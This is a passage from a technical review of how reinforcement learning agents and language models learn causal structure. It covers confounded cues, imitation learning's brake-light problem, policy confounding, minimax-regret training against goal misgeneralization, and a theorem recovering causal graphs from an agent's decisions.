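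The workshop paper mentions another shortcut. The practice interventions set variables to 5 and the quiz sets them to −5, so that agents cannot just repeat remembered values. But because the equations are linear, an agent can flip the sign of the remembered values instead. In the example above, setting B to 5 sends D to about −5, so setting B to −5 sends D to about 5. An agent could intervene on each variable once, store the results and flip their signs in the quiz. The hidden confounder wouldn't mislead it, because the stored results reflect genuine causal effects, but the agent wouldn't need to know which variables affect each other directly.

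Dasgupta and colleagues also tested quadratic equations, in which a cause with value x contributes in proportion to x + x². Interventional agents again scored well above the best observational agents. Sign-flipping fails in this version, since a cause at 5 contributes 30 and a cause at −5 contributes 20. But both contributions are positive, so for direct effects the variable that was highest during practice would usually be highest in the quiz too. The experiments are good evidence that outcome reward can teach a network to find and use causal effects, but weaker evidence that the network reconstructs a graph.

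### Telling a chain from a fork

Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, used the same training method on a task where the agent must name the correct causal structure. The environment has three variables that switch on and off like lights. In the "chain" model, the first light triggers the second, which triggers the third, with a one-step delay each time. In the "fork" model, the first light triggers both of the others, the third after a delay of two steps. The lights usually flash in the same order in both models. In the fork, the first light confounds the other two, so the link from the second to the third is spurious. The agent watches a short sequence and earns one point for naming the right model.

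Lansdell's "confounded" condition showed the agent only the lights, and the agent failed to learn the task. It could see the confounder, but the second light follows the first so faithfully that the two are almost never apart. The people in the coin game's logs who always followed C created the same difficulty. (The second light does come on spontaneously without the first in about one step in 110, which leaves a trace of information.)

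The other conditions added random flashes of the second and third lights. If the second light flashes at random and the third follows, the structure is probably a chain. Agents learned the task within a few thousand training trials, whether they caused the extra flashes themselves or only saw a marker for each one. In a harder version, Lansdell presented the lights as blurred pixels in an image. Agents that caused the flashes or saw markers again needed a few thousand trials, while agents that saw unmarked flashes needed closer to fifty thousand.

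The reward rule was the same throughout, so these differences come from the data. If the data include interventions, an agent can evidently learn from them without performing them or recognising them as interventions, though it learns more slowly. The trial counts refer to the slow training of the weights. Once trained, an agent identifies the model from a single short sequence.

Lansdell's last experiment tested whether an agent could act on what it had learned by watching. In a small grid world, only one of three buttons opens the door, and the working button may differ in each trial. For 20 steps, the agent watches a white object bounce around and occasionally open the door. It then has 10 steps to press the right button and reach the exit, which is too few to try every button. After about 200,000 trials, it succeeded in a high proportion of attempts. It could not have done so by copying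 the object, which moves at random. Because the movement is random, nothing hidden influences both the object's path and the door, which makes the task easier than learning from most recordings of the real world.

### Learning from somebody else's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent without any reward. It learned by imitating records of an expert that first intervened on each of five variables and then used the results to maximise a chosen variable. They argue that this can work because the agent can copy the same routine of experiments in any world. The results give it all the information it needs to choose well, and it can learn from examples how to turn them into choices.

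The test required more than copying. In the training records, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly, although hidden common causes could make them correlate. In the test worlds, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. When asked to maximise E, the agent still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched four simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value or choosing by correlation.

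In another experiment with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to intervene once on each of these and on no others, even for combinations of variables it had not seen in training. But it had to intervene during the test itself, because observing the new world was not enough.

These results are consistent with the earlier point that learning from logs is risky, because the logs here contained interventions and the expert based its decisions on results that the agent could also see. Schulte and Poupart likewise hold that demonstrations are safe only if the learner sees everything the demonstrator saw. Lampinen and colleagues themselves stress that confounding remains a problem for passive learners.

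They also studied how explanations affect learning. In one environment, objects differ in colour, shape and texture. One of these features matters in each episode, and the agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in that feature. It can find out which feature matters by using a magic wand to change an object's features and then picking it up. During training, the agent also had to predict explanations that the environment supplied, such as that the object was correct because its shape was unique. Agents that did not have to predict explanations learned and generalised less readily.

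In a confounded version, the rewarded object was unique in all three features, so no outcome could show which one mattered. When a different object was later unique in each feature, agents that had predicted explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on texture explanations tended to choose the one with the unique texture. The explanations could guide this choice only because whoever wrote them already knew, or had decided, which feature should count.

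Finally, Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could then experiment and choose correctly when the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Its training text presumably contained many reports of experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that such data are still experimental even if the model only reads about them.

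### Later reinforcement learning results

Agents have done less well on the blicket detector, a game that psychologists devised to study causal learning in children. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. One blicket is enough under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires a combination. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which deep reinforcement learning agents and agents trained by imitation learned the causal structures they saw in training but failed on new configurations. Dasgupta and Lampinen found the opposite. The number of structures in training may explain part of the difference, since Lampinen and colleagues found that generalisation depended on the variety of graphs, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

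*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents in four environments where a hidden binary variable, fixed for the whole episode, determines the best behaviour. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm succeeded in 60–87% of episodes, against 98–99% for an agent given the hidden variable. Adding a recurrent classifier that infers the variable from the episode so far closed the gap. The paper concludes that standard reinforcement learning cannot solve such problems. That seems too strong, since Dasgupta and colleagues trained their agents with a standard algorithm. Their agents could accumulate evidence about the current episode in memory, which may explain the different result.

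Other researchers build causal structure into the agent. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that maintains an explicit set of causal graphs, one for each condition of its environment, and intervenes out of curiosity to refine them. Researchers can inspect this agent's causal beliefs, but the design can't show that outcome reward alone would have produced them.

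### Language models as experimenters

Most of the newest experiments test already trained language models without training them on the task, so the results show what the models can do but not which part of their training taught them to do it. Lu and colleagues did train language models on outcome reward, but every problem included the causal graph, so the models had to calculate with a graph rather than discover one.

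*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a language model in a simulated laboratory with a new random SCM in each episode. The model receives measurements of crystals, can adjust the properties of one crystal, and must predict the resonance frequency of another. It also writes down its current causal graph at each step. *CausaLab* scores the graph by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and invented edges.

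| GPT-5.2-high on six-variable graphs | Correct predictions | F1 of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Only observes | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observes and intervenes | 80% | 0.80 |

With interventions, the model recovered the graph much better but predicted somewhat worse. The prediction task partly explains this. Nobody intervenes on the second crystal, and the model can see all its properties except the frequency, so it needs only an equation for frequency and can be wrong about the rest of the graph. Similarly, the learner that sees X and guesses Y scores 0.74 points without needing to know whether X affects Y. In Dasgupta's quiz, by contrast, the environment intervenes before it gives the reward, so correlational reasoning loses points.

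Many of the failures in CausaLab came from stopping too early. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the permitted interventions unused, and failed runs ended with hypotheses that contradicted the model's own data. Instructing the model to check its hypothesis against the data raised accuracy on four-variable graphs from 48% to 60%.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Richards, Gopnik and Precup (2026) let adults and language models experiment freely with a blicket detector. Some of the models came close to human accuracy but often explored less efficiently. Both people and models had more trouble with conjunctive rules.

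*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compares language models with PC, a classical algorithm that infers a graph from statistical independences, combined with a simple rule for choosing interventions. PC with this rule achieved a directed-edge F1 of 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9% for GPT-5.4. Random graphs scored 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 appears to have done no better than guessing. The language models tended to propose too many edges, while PC proposed few and was more often right. The ranking is provisional because Deb and colleagues describe these results as an audit of their benchmark, whose dense graphs raise the scores of random guesses.

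### What a single confounded task leaves out

Dasgupta's and Lansdell's agents show that outcome reward can produce causal inference. Dasgupta's agents received no causal labels and no reward for a correct graph, yet they beat every possible strategy based on correlations alone. Their training had two features that a single confounded task lacks. The causal structure changed between episodes, so no fixed choice worked in every episode, and the reward depended on the effect of an intervention.

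Variety alone would not have been enough. If the coin game alternates between the two worlds but the agent can only watch X and guess Y, guessing X is the best policy in both, so the agent earns no extra reward by finding out which world it is in. Theorems about training across environments address how much variety is needed when the reward does depend on interventions.

An agent that can set X but trains only in the confounded world has no more reason to investigate. It tries paying, finds that this loses 0.1 points on average, and stops. That is the right decision in the confounded world, and the agent reached it by intervening, but it has learned a fixed habit instead of a procedure for testing whether X matters. In the twin world, it would still not pay and would average 0.5 points, when paying would have earned 0.64.

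## Why do agents that act for themselves still use confounded cues?

An agent that chooses its own actions can learn what they do, but it doesn't control everything it observes. A self-driving car controls its steering and brakes, but not the daylight or the traffic. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that trains where traffic is heavy by day and light at night, because the sun and people's routines govern both brightness and traffic. The car's interventions on its own controls don't break the link between the two. If it learns to treat brightness as a sign of traffic, it may fail when a big event fills the roads at night.

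The learner that sees X and guesses Y is in the same position, because it controls its guess but not X. Whether it is a mistake to use X depends on whether the learner can also see C.

### Hidden causes and visible causes

If C is hidden, guessing X is the best policy in training, although its reward falls from 0.74 to 0.26 when the relation between X and C reverses. An agent could instead ignore X and guess at random, which earns 0.5 both before and after the reversal, but it would earn 0.24 less per round for as long as the old relation holds. If the relation reverses with probability r, guessing X earns 0.74 − 0.48r on average, which is better than random guessing when r is below 0.5.

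If C is visible, X adds nothing, because Y depends only on C. The policies "guess C" and "guess X" differ only in the rounds where C and X disagree. In those rounds, following C pays 0.8 on average and following X pays 0.2. If d is the share of such rounds, relying on X costs

$$0.6 \times d$$

points a round. In training, d is 0.1 and the cost is only 0.06. After the reversal, d is 0.9 and the cost is 0.54. If X always matched C in training, the cost would be zero, and reward could not distinguish the two policies at all.

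| What the agent sees | Policy | Reward in training | Reward after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only X | Guess X | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Only X | Guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X and C | Guess C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| X and C | Guess X | 0.74 | 0.26 |

So relying on X is optimal in the first row and a failure of learning in the last. Real observations can fall between these two cases. Suppose the agent has a sensor that reports C correctly 80% of the time, while X matches C 90% of the time. When the two disagree, X is more likely to be right, so the best policy in training follows X. A test for failures of learning therefore has to give the agent a clear view of C.

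### Shifting the hidden cause

Ding and colleagues model this kind of confounding with an extension of the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning task in terms of states, actions, rewards and transitions. At each step, an unobserved variable $c_t$ influences several components of the next state:

$$s^i_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{P}^i_t(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, c_t), \qquad c_t \sim P^c_t$$

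Here $s^i$ is one component of the state, such as brightness or traffic density. The policy sets the action $a_t$ without regard to $c_t$, and $c_t$ does not enter the reward directly, so the effects of the actions are unconfounded and only the components of the state are spuriously correlated. In deployment, the distribution $P^c$ changes while the mechanisms $\mathcal{P}^i$ stay the same. Ding and colleagues look for the policy with the highest reward under the worst distribution of $c_t$ within distance σ of the training distribution.

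Earlier work on robust reinforcement learning mostly prepares agents for small, unstructured changes. Ding and colleagues prove that this can fail badly when the confounder shifts. In their example, only the first of T actions matters. Action 0 leads to a state that pays one point at every later step if c is 0 and nothing if c is 1, and action 1 does the reverse. In training, c is always 0. The conventional robust agent chooses action 0, because the unstructured changes it prepares for hurt both actions alike. If c is then 1 three times in four, it earns 1 + (T − 1)/4 points on average, while an agent that tosses a coin between the actions earns 1 + (T − 1)/2 whatever c does. (The theorem covers every σ above 1/2, but this shift moves three quarters of the probability, so the proof as printed needs σ to be at least 3/4.)

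As in the coin game with C hidden, the protection lowers the reward earned in training. The agent that tosses a coin gives up nearly half the points that action 0 would have earned.

### Eight tasks with a swapped correlation

In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the cause is mostly visible. They built four driving tasks in the simulator Carla and four robot-arm tasks in Robosuite. The state is a list of 12 to 110 numbers, so the agent has no images to interpret. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, and then changed the correlation. They scaled the scores so that SAC gets 1.00 in its training environment. RSC-SAC is their own method.

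| Task | What changes in the test | SAC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Traffic is heavy at night instead of by day | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Trucks are fast and motorcycles slow | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Green and red cubes swap sides of the table | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | A cube moves to the other side for each shape of dirty area | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross on red instead of green | 0.81 | 1.04 |
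| Behavior | Another driver slows down to block the car instead of speeding up | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Stack | Cube and plate are on opposite sides instead of the same side | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Door | The handle is low where it used to be high, and vice versa | 0.08 | 0.61 |

Lift is the clearest case of a false link. A cube's colour doesn't affect how to lift it, so an arm that used only the cube's position would have done just as well. Ding and colleagues class the first four tasks as distractions of this kind. In the last four, both correlated features matter to the task, which makes the scores harder to interpret. In Behavior, an agent has to drive differently around a blocking driver than around an aggressive one, so even an agent without any false link might have done badly. Stack requires a movement across the table that the arm never practised.

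Three robust methods that prepare the agent for small perturbations averaged 0.31 to 0.39 across the eight tasks, below SAC's 0.40. Noise around the recorded states is unlikely to turn a green cube on the left into a red one.

RSC-SAC creates such cases deliberately. It picks one component of a recorded state at random, say the colour, and looks for another record that differs a lot in that component and little in the rest. It copies that record's value into the original state and uses a learned model to predict the next state and reward. The policy then trains on a mixture of real and altered records. This resembles a simulated intervention on X, but the model is learned from the same confounded data, so it could also wrongly predict effects from colour. To discourage this, Ding and colleagues give the model an explicit causal graph and penalise unnecessary edges. Without the graph, the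 score on Behavior fell from 1.02 to 0.51.

The method barely reduced performance in the training environments, where it scored between 0.92 and 1.06. However, the swaps sometimes break true causal links as well as false ones. Altering between 20% and 70% of the records worked well, altering 1% gave no protection, and altering more than 80% hurt performance everywhere. Ding and colleagues tested the method only on low-dimensional states, where one number often corresponds to one meaningful feature, whereas swapping a single pixel in an image would achieve little.

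### A shortcut beside the right answer

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* includes a simpler experiment with CartPole, a game in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent needs only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The experimenters added eight features that signalled the best action during training and became pure noise in the test. One agent trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, another standard algorithm) on all 12 features, and another trained on only the four real ones. The maximum return is 500.

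| Pole | Features the agent sees | Return in training | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All 12 | 416 | 15 |
| Standard | 4 real | 500 | 500 |
| Long | All 12 | 460 | 23 |
| Long | 4 real | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy | All 12 | 490 | 14 |
| Heavy | 4 real | 346 | 347 |

This test measures reliance almost directly, because it changes only the eight added inputs and not the physics. The agent with all 12 features could have learned to balance the pole from the four real ones, as the other agent did, but it relied so heavily on the added inputs that the pole fell almost at once without them.

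The name CausalPPO is misleading for the agent with four features. The experimenters knew which features were real and gave it only those, so it did no causal selection itself. The comparison shows how much a shortcut can hurt performance, but not how an agent could discover that a feature is a shortcut. With the heavy pole, the agent with the shortcut received far more reward in training, so anyone choosing between the two by training reward would have picked the wrong one.

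### Why a network settles on the cue

A network doesn't consider all policies and pick the best. It changes its weights in small steps towards higher reward, and a small model shows how this can favour X even when C is in view. Write X and C as −1 or 1, and let the policy guess Y=1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

$$z = w_X X + w_C\, aC$$

The number a measures how strongly C registers in the input, and might be 1 for a clean measurement and 0.1 for a faint detail in an image. Both weights start at zero, where the slope of the average reward is 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.12 for $w_X$ and 0.25 × 0.6 × a = 0.15a for $w_C$. If a is 1, the network learns C faster, as it should. If a is 0.1, the weight on X grows eight times as fast as the weight on C, although C is the better predictor.

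Once the policy relies on X, it learns C more slowly. Suppose it has come to follow X 99% of the time while $w_C$ is still near zero. The factor 0.25 in both slopes was the product of the probabilities of the two guesses, 0.5 × 0.5. That product is now 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so the slope for $w_C$ is about 25 times smaller than at the start. The policy already earns almost 0.74 out of a possible 0.80, and it rarely tries the guess that would reveal the difference. C and X disagree in one round in ten, and the policy follows C in only one in a hundred of those rounds, or about once in 1,000 rounds overall. The slope never reaches zero, so with unlimited training the policy would come to favor C over X in this model, but training may well stop long before that.

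The CartPole result fits this account, since the added features signalled the best action, while the network had to compute it from the real ones. The result doesn't prove the account, because we can't tell from the reported returns which features the network learned first.

A designer who watches only the reward may not notice the problem. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, note that a policy based on a spurious correlation can falsely appear optimal in training if most of the data contain that correlation. They study fixed datasets, but Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, showed that this confusion also occurs in online reinforcement learning and can cause catastrophic failure after even a mild shift. They attribute it largely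 to the policy that collects the data. If that policy explores too little, many algorithms learn the false link, including some with formal guarantees of near-optimal behaviour. Those guarantees concern reward in the training environment, so a policy that guesses X would meet one that allows a loss of 0.06 points a round.

Lyle and colleagues propose an exploration strategy that lets the agent test causal hypotheses by interacting with its environment. They report that the strategy avoided confusion better than existing methods. Training across many environments in which the correlation varies can also produce rounds where the cue and the cause don't match.

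### Cues that the agent's own policy creates

In the coin game, the world determines how often X and C disagree, but in a task with many steps, the agent's own behaviour can determine it. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives the example of a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent sees its location and whether it has the key, and it earns a point only if it reaches the door with the key. It always starts near the key. Once it has learned to fetch the key first, it is never in the far part of the corridor without it. Location then predicts success there just as well as having the key does, and a network can ignore the key without losing any reward. An agent that ignores the key will head straight for the door without it if it starts next to the door.

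Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding because the policy is the common cause of the cue and the outcome. In the coin game's terms, d falls towards zero as the agent settles on its policy, and so does the penalty for relying on the cue.

They demonstrated the effect in a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must remember it, because reaching the goal of that colour earns one point and reaching the other goal loses one. Each step subtracts 0.1 points. An agent that always takes the upper path for one colour and the lower path for the other can forget the signal, since the agent's location reveals the colour. In the test, a patch of ice makes the agent slip from one path to the other.

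PPO agents at first improved both with and without ice. As they committed to their two paths, their return in training stayed high, but further training on the same reward lowered their return on the ice, because the reward no longer penalised a policy that forgot the signal.

DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, performed optimally in both versions when it kept its last 100,000 experiences, many of which came from older, less settled policies. When it kept only the last 10,000, its return on the ice also declined, unless it continued to take a random action 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but random noise was not always enough in the corridor with the key, probably because it seldom took the agent all the way to the door without the key. All these environments are small grid worlds, and Suau and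 colleagues leave open how much the effect matters in realistic ones.

Suau argues that part of the remedy is already in common use. Many algorithms weight each update by the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the situation. Suppose a network's only input is location. In 99% of visits to some location, the agent has the key and earns 1, and in the other 1% it lacks the key and earns 0. The average is 0.99, so the advantages are 0.01 and −0.99. When each advantage is multiplied by its frequency, the successes and the failures contribute 0.0099 each, in opposite directions. With raw values, the successes would contribute 0.99 and the failures nothing.

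In Suau's experiments in three simple environments, agents trained on raw values failed away from their usual paths, while agents trained on advantages coped. But the advantage can only amplify failures that occur in the data. PPO normally uses advantages too, and it still learned to rely on confounded cues in the maze. He found that batch size and the way an algorithm rescales advantages also strongly affect what the network learns, which may explain the difference.

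### Imitation and the brake light

Confounded cues are a harder problem for agents that learn by imitation than for agents that act for themselves. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images, which include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly on the road, while an identical network trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

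Suppose the driver alternates between 180 video frames without braking and 20 frames of braking, and the light shows whether the driver braked in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends, so it predicts 99% of the driver's actions. But a car that follows this rule and starts with its light off will never brake.

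The brake light is an effect of braking, but it also predicts the driver's next action. De Haan and colleagues explain this by treating the previous state and action as the confounder, since these influence both the current light and whatever the driver is now responding to. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead identifies the hazard on the road as the common cause of the braking and the light. This hazard is often visible through the windscreen.

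More information can therefore make an imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in five control tasks and video games. The demonstrations and the kind of network were otherwise the same, but imitators that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that did not, or failed completely. In the game Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite a similar result from a driving simulator. An imitator that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely.

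This mistake cannot show up in the imitator's training score because that score comes from situations the expert created, where the light nearly always matches the expert's next action. In deployment, the imitator's own actions control the light.

De Haan and colleagues used outcome reward to correct the mistake. They trained one network to imitate the expert from any subset of the input variables, so each subset gave a different policy. They then ran some of these policies, recorded only the total reward of each episode, and estimated which variables helped and which hurt. In two of the control tasks, a few tens of episodes were enough to select the true causes and leave out the previous action. In Pong, where the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. The method requires inputs that separate the variables,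 and the results were worse when the researchers mixed the variables together in one of the control tasks.

Reward corrects a car's reliance on the brake light because the light depends on the car's own actions. A car that copies the light soon meets a hazard with its light off, fails to brake, and crashes, which lowers its return. This correction requires training episodes that include hazards and a reward that counts crashes. Driving doesn't change the brightness outside, so a car that relies on brightness continues to see busy days and quiet nights, and the mistake never lowers its return. In the maze, the agent's habit keeps it on paths where the habit succeeds.

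Imitators may also lack information that the expert had, like the tail lights missing from the drone recordings of drivers. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a horn that a camera cannot record. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) adds causes that are also hidden from the expert. In its example, airline staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that is missing from the data. Final prices also depend on fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the margins. If these fluctuations persist, an imitator that predicts prices from past records learns to reproduce them as if they were part of the staff's strategy, however many records it has. Shao and colleagues remove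 this bias with instrumental variables.

An agent that set prices itself and was rewarded with the profit would have no reason to copy the staff's prices or their fluctuations. But it still wouldn't observe the seasons and events. More training for reward wouldn't change that, just as it wouldn't let a car without a microphone detect a horn.

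## How varied must training be before the true causal structure is learned?

One remedy for a confounded cue is to add training episodes in which the cue fails. How well this works depends more on whether the agent can recognise those episodes, and on what the training optimises, than on how many there are.

### Diluting a false link

Suppose again that an agent sees X but not C and guesses Y. In a share q of the training episodes, the designer sets X by coin toss, and nothing marks these episodes as different. Guessing X earns 0.74 points in an ordinary episode and 0.5 in a randomised one, so on average it earns

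$$0.74(1-q) + 0.5q = 0.74 - 0.24q$$

Guessing X earns more than 0.5 for every q below 1. Even if the designer randomises X in 99% of episodes, guessing X earns about 0.502, and no other policy available to the agent earns more. Randomising X makes the cue less useful but never harmful, so ignoring it never earns a higher reward.

Episodes that reverse the relation, so that X matches C with probability 0.1, have a larger effect. As before, guessing X earns less reward than guessing at random once q exceeds one half, but the best policy is then to guess the opposite of X, which relies on X just as heavily. A policy can therefore gain reward by using X unless exactly half of the episodes are reversed.

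If each episode is labeled as ordinary or reversed, the agent can guess X in ordinary episodes and the opposite of X in reversed ones, and earn 0.74 in both, whatever the value of q. Without a label, it has to infer the type of episode. X alone doesn't help, because it is a fair coin flip in both types. But if an episode has several rounds and the agent sees Y after each one, it can check whether X and Y match. Each match multiplies the odds that the episode is ordinary rather than reversed by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and each mismatch divides them by the same number. Starting from even odds, four matches and one mismatch give odds of about 23 to 1 that the episode is ordinary.

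Meta-reinforcement learning can train a network to make this kind of inference. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) instead builds it into the planner, which keeps a joint belief about the state of the world and the kind of environment.

### Average reward and regret in each environment

Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy would, and it can differ between environments. The table gives the regret of several policies in the coin game, measured against the best policy that uses the same inputs.

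| What the agent sees | Policy | Ordinary | X randomised | X reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only X | Guess X | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Only X | Guess at random | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| X and a label | Guess X, or its opposite when reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X and C | Guess X | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| X and C | Guess C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that sees only X can't do well in both ordinary and reversed episodes. If it follows X with probability p, it forgoes 0.48(1 − p) points in ordinary episodes and 0.48p in reversed ones. The larger of the two shortfalls is smallest at p = 0.5, where both are 0.24 points.

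If C is visible, an agent can achieve zero regret in every environment, but training on average reward may not produce such an agent. Suppose the training process accepts any policy whose average reward is within 0.1 points of the best. If a share s of the episodes is reversed and the rest are ordinary, guessing X earns 0.06 + 0.48s less than the best policy on average, so the process accepts it as long as reversed episodes make up less than about 8% of the total. A process that required regret below 0.1 in every environment would reject guessing X, however rare the reversed episodes were.

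In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove general versions of both halves of this example. They describe a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the proportion of training mazes that distinguish these goals is smaller than the error that training tolerates, a policy that always goes to the corner can count as near-optimal. If training instead minimises the largest expected regret over all mazes, every policy that is near-optimal by that measure performs nearly optimally on any mix of those mazes.

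In their grid-world experiments, standard training on a fixed mix of mazes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Methods that keep selecting high-regret mazes were more robust, although some agents still pursued the wrong goal. The guarantee requires that designers can generate the rare mazes and that the reward is correct in them. It also assumes that the agent sees which maze it is in. If it doesn't, the guarantee must allow for the smallest worst-case regret that any single policy can achieve, which is 0.24 in the coin game with C hidden.

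### The causal world-model theorem

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must encode an approximate causal model of its environment. The coin game shows why one might expect this. The confounded world and the twin world produce the same records of X and Y. Suppose the agent learns that somebody has flipped X, swapping 0s and 1s. In the confounded world, Y still follows C, so the best guess is the opposite of X. In the twin world, Y follows the new value of X, so the best guess is still X. Each guess earns 0.74 in the world where it is best and 0.26 in the other. An agent that reliably does well after the flip must therefore have information about whether X affects Y, wherever that information came from.

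In the theorem, the agent observes some variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility (a reward) that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is at most δ under every permitted shift.

Richens and Everitt allow shifts they call local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f doesn't depend on any other variable. Setting X to 1 and flipping X are both local interventions. They also allow mixtures, in which each of several local interventions happens with a given probability. Randomising X, for example, is an equal mixture of setting it to 0 and setting it to 1. A shift may also hide some of the agent's inputs. Richens and Everitt exclude shifts that would make one variable depend on another in a new way, because some of these would create a causal cycle, and identifying which ones would require already knowing the graph.

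The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect any environment variable that influences the utility. A guess about Y meets this condition, but most control tasks don't.
- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. Otherwise an agent could do well under every shift while knowing nothing.
- The set of variables includes all common causes, and the agent has low regret under shifts to every one of them, including those it can't observe.
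- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the list of variables and the utility function.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, knowing the optimal decisions under all permitted shifts is enough to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility, including variables that influence it only through what the agent observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome without changing the expected utility of any decision. If the agent is only near-optimal, the recovered probabilities are approximate, and their errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose low-regret decisions under known shifts.

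The Causal Hierarchy Theorem showed that observational data are almost never enough to answer interventional questions. However, these questions can almost always be answered from the optimal decisions under all local shifts. This is surprising because a decision seems to carry so little information, only a single bit in the coin game.

### Reading the graph from the agent's choices

The proof extracts numbers from such decisions by gradually changing a shift until the decision switches. Suppose we want the probability p that Y is 1 when we set both C and X to 1. We hide all inputs from the agent and tell it that with probability q we set C and X to 1 and let Y respond, and otherwise we set Y to 0.

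The chance that Y is 1 is then qp. An optimal agent guesses 0 while q is small and switches to 1 when qp passes one half, so the switch point gives

$$p = \frac{1}{2\,q_{crit}}$$

In the confounded world, the agent switches at q = 0.625, so p is 0.8. We can find this switching point by trying many values of q and recording only the agent's guesses, without observing C or Y.

If we repeat the procedure with C set to 1 and X set to 0, the switch point is again 0.625, so X has no effect on Y when C is 1. When we set C to 0, Y is usually 0, so the other part of the mixture has to set Y to 1. The agent now switches from guessing 1 to guessing 0, again at 0.625 for both values of X, so Y is 0 with probability 0.8. We can infer from these guesses that there is an edge from C to Y and none from X to Y. In the twin world, the same procedure gives a switch point of about 0.676 for each value of X.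 This means that Y is 1 with probability 0.74 when X is 1 and 0.26 when X is 0, so that world has an edge from X to Y.

The general calculation uses the difference in expected utility between two decisions. Call this difference Δ₁ under the shift we want to study and Δ₀ under a reference shift that fixes every variable and makes the other decision better. Under the mixture, the difference is qΔ₁ + (1 − q)Δ₀, which is zero at

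$$q_{crit} = \frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_0 - \Delta_1}$$

We get Δ₀ from the known utility function and the switch point from the agent's behaviour, so we can solve for Δ₁. The procedure starts with the variables that enter the utility directly, then works back to their causes, and then to the causes of those causes.

It can even recover the edge from C to X, although X has no effect on Y. This time we let the agent see X. With probability q, we set C and Y to 1 and let X respond. Otherwise, we set X to 1 and Y to 0. When the agent sees X = 1, Y = 1 has weight 0.9q and Y = 0 has weight 1 − q. The agent switches when these are equal, at q = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. If we set C to 0 instead, with Y still set to 1, the agent switches at q = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. These two points imply that X is 1 with probability 0.9 when C is 1 and 0.1 when C is 0.

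An imperfect agent makes the measurements less precise. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, the switch that should come at 0.625 could come anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.69, and the estimate of p could be between 0.73 and 0.89. An edge that changes p by less than this uncertainty may go undetected, but the recovered graph has no false edges because the proof includes an edge only if the error bounds rule out its absence.

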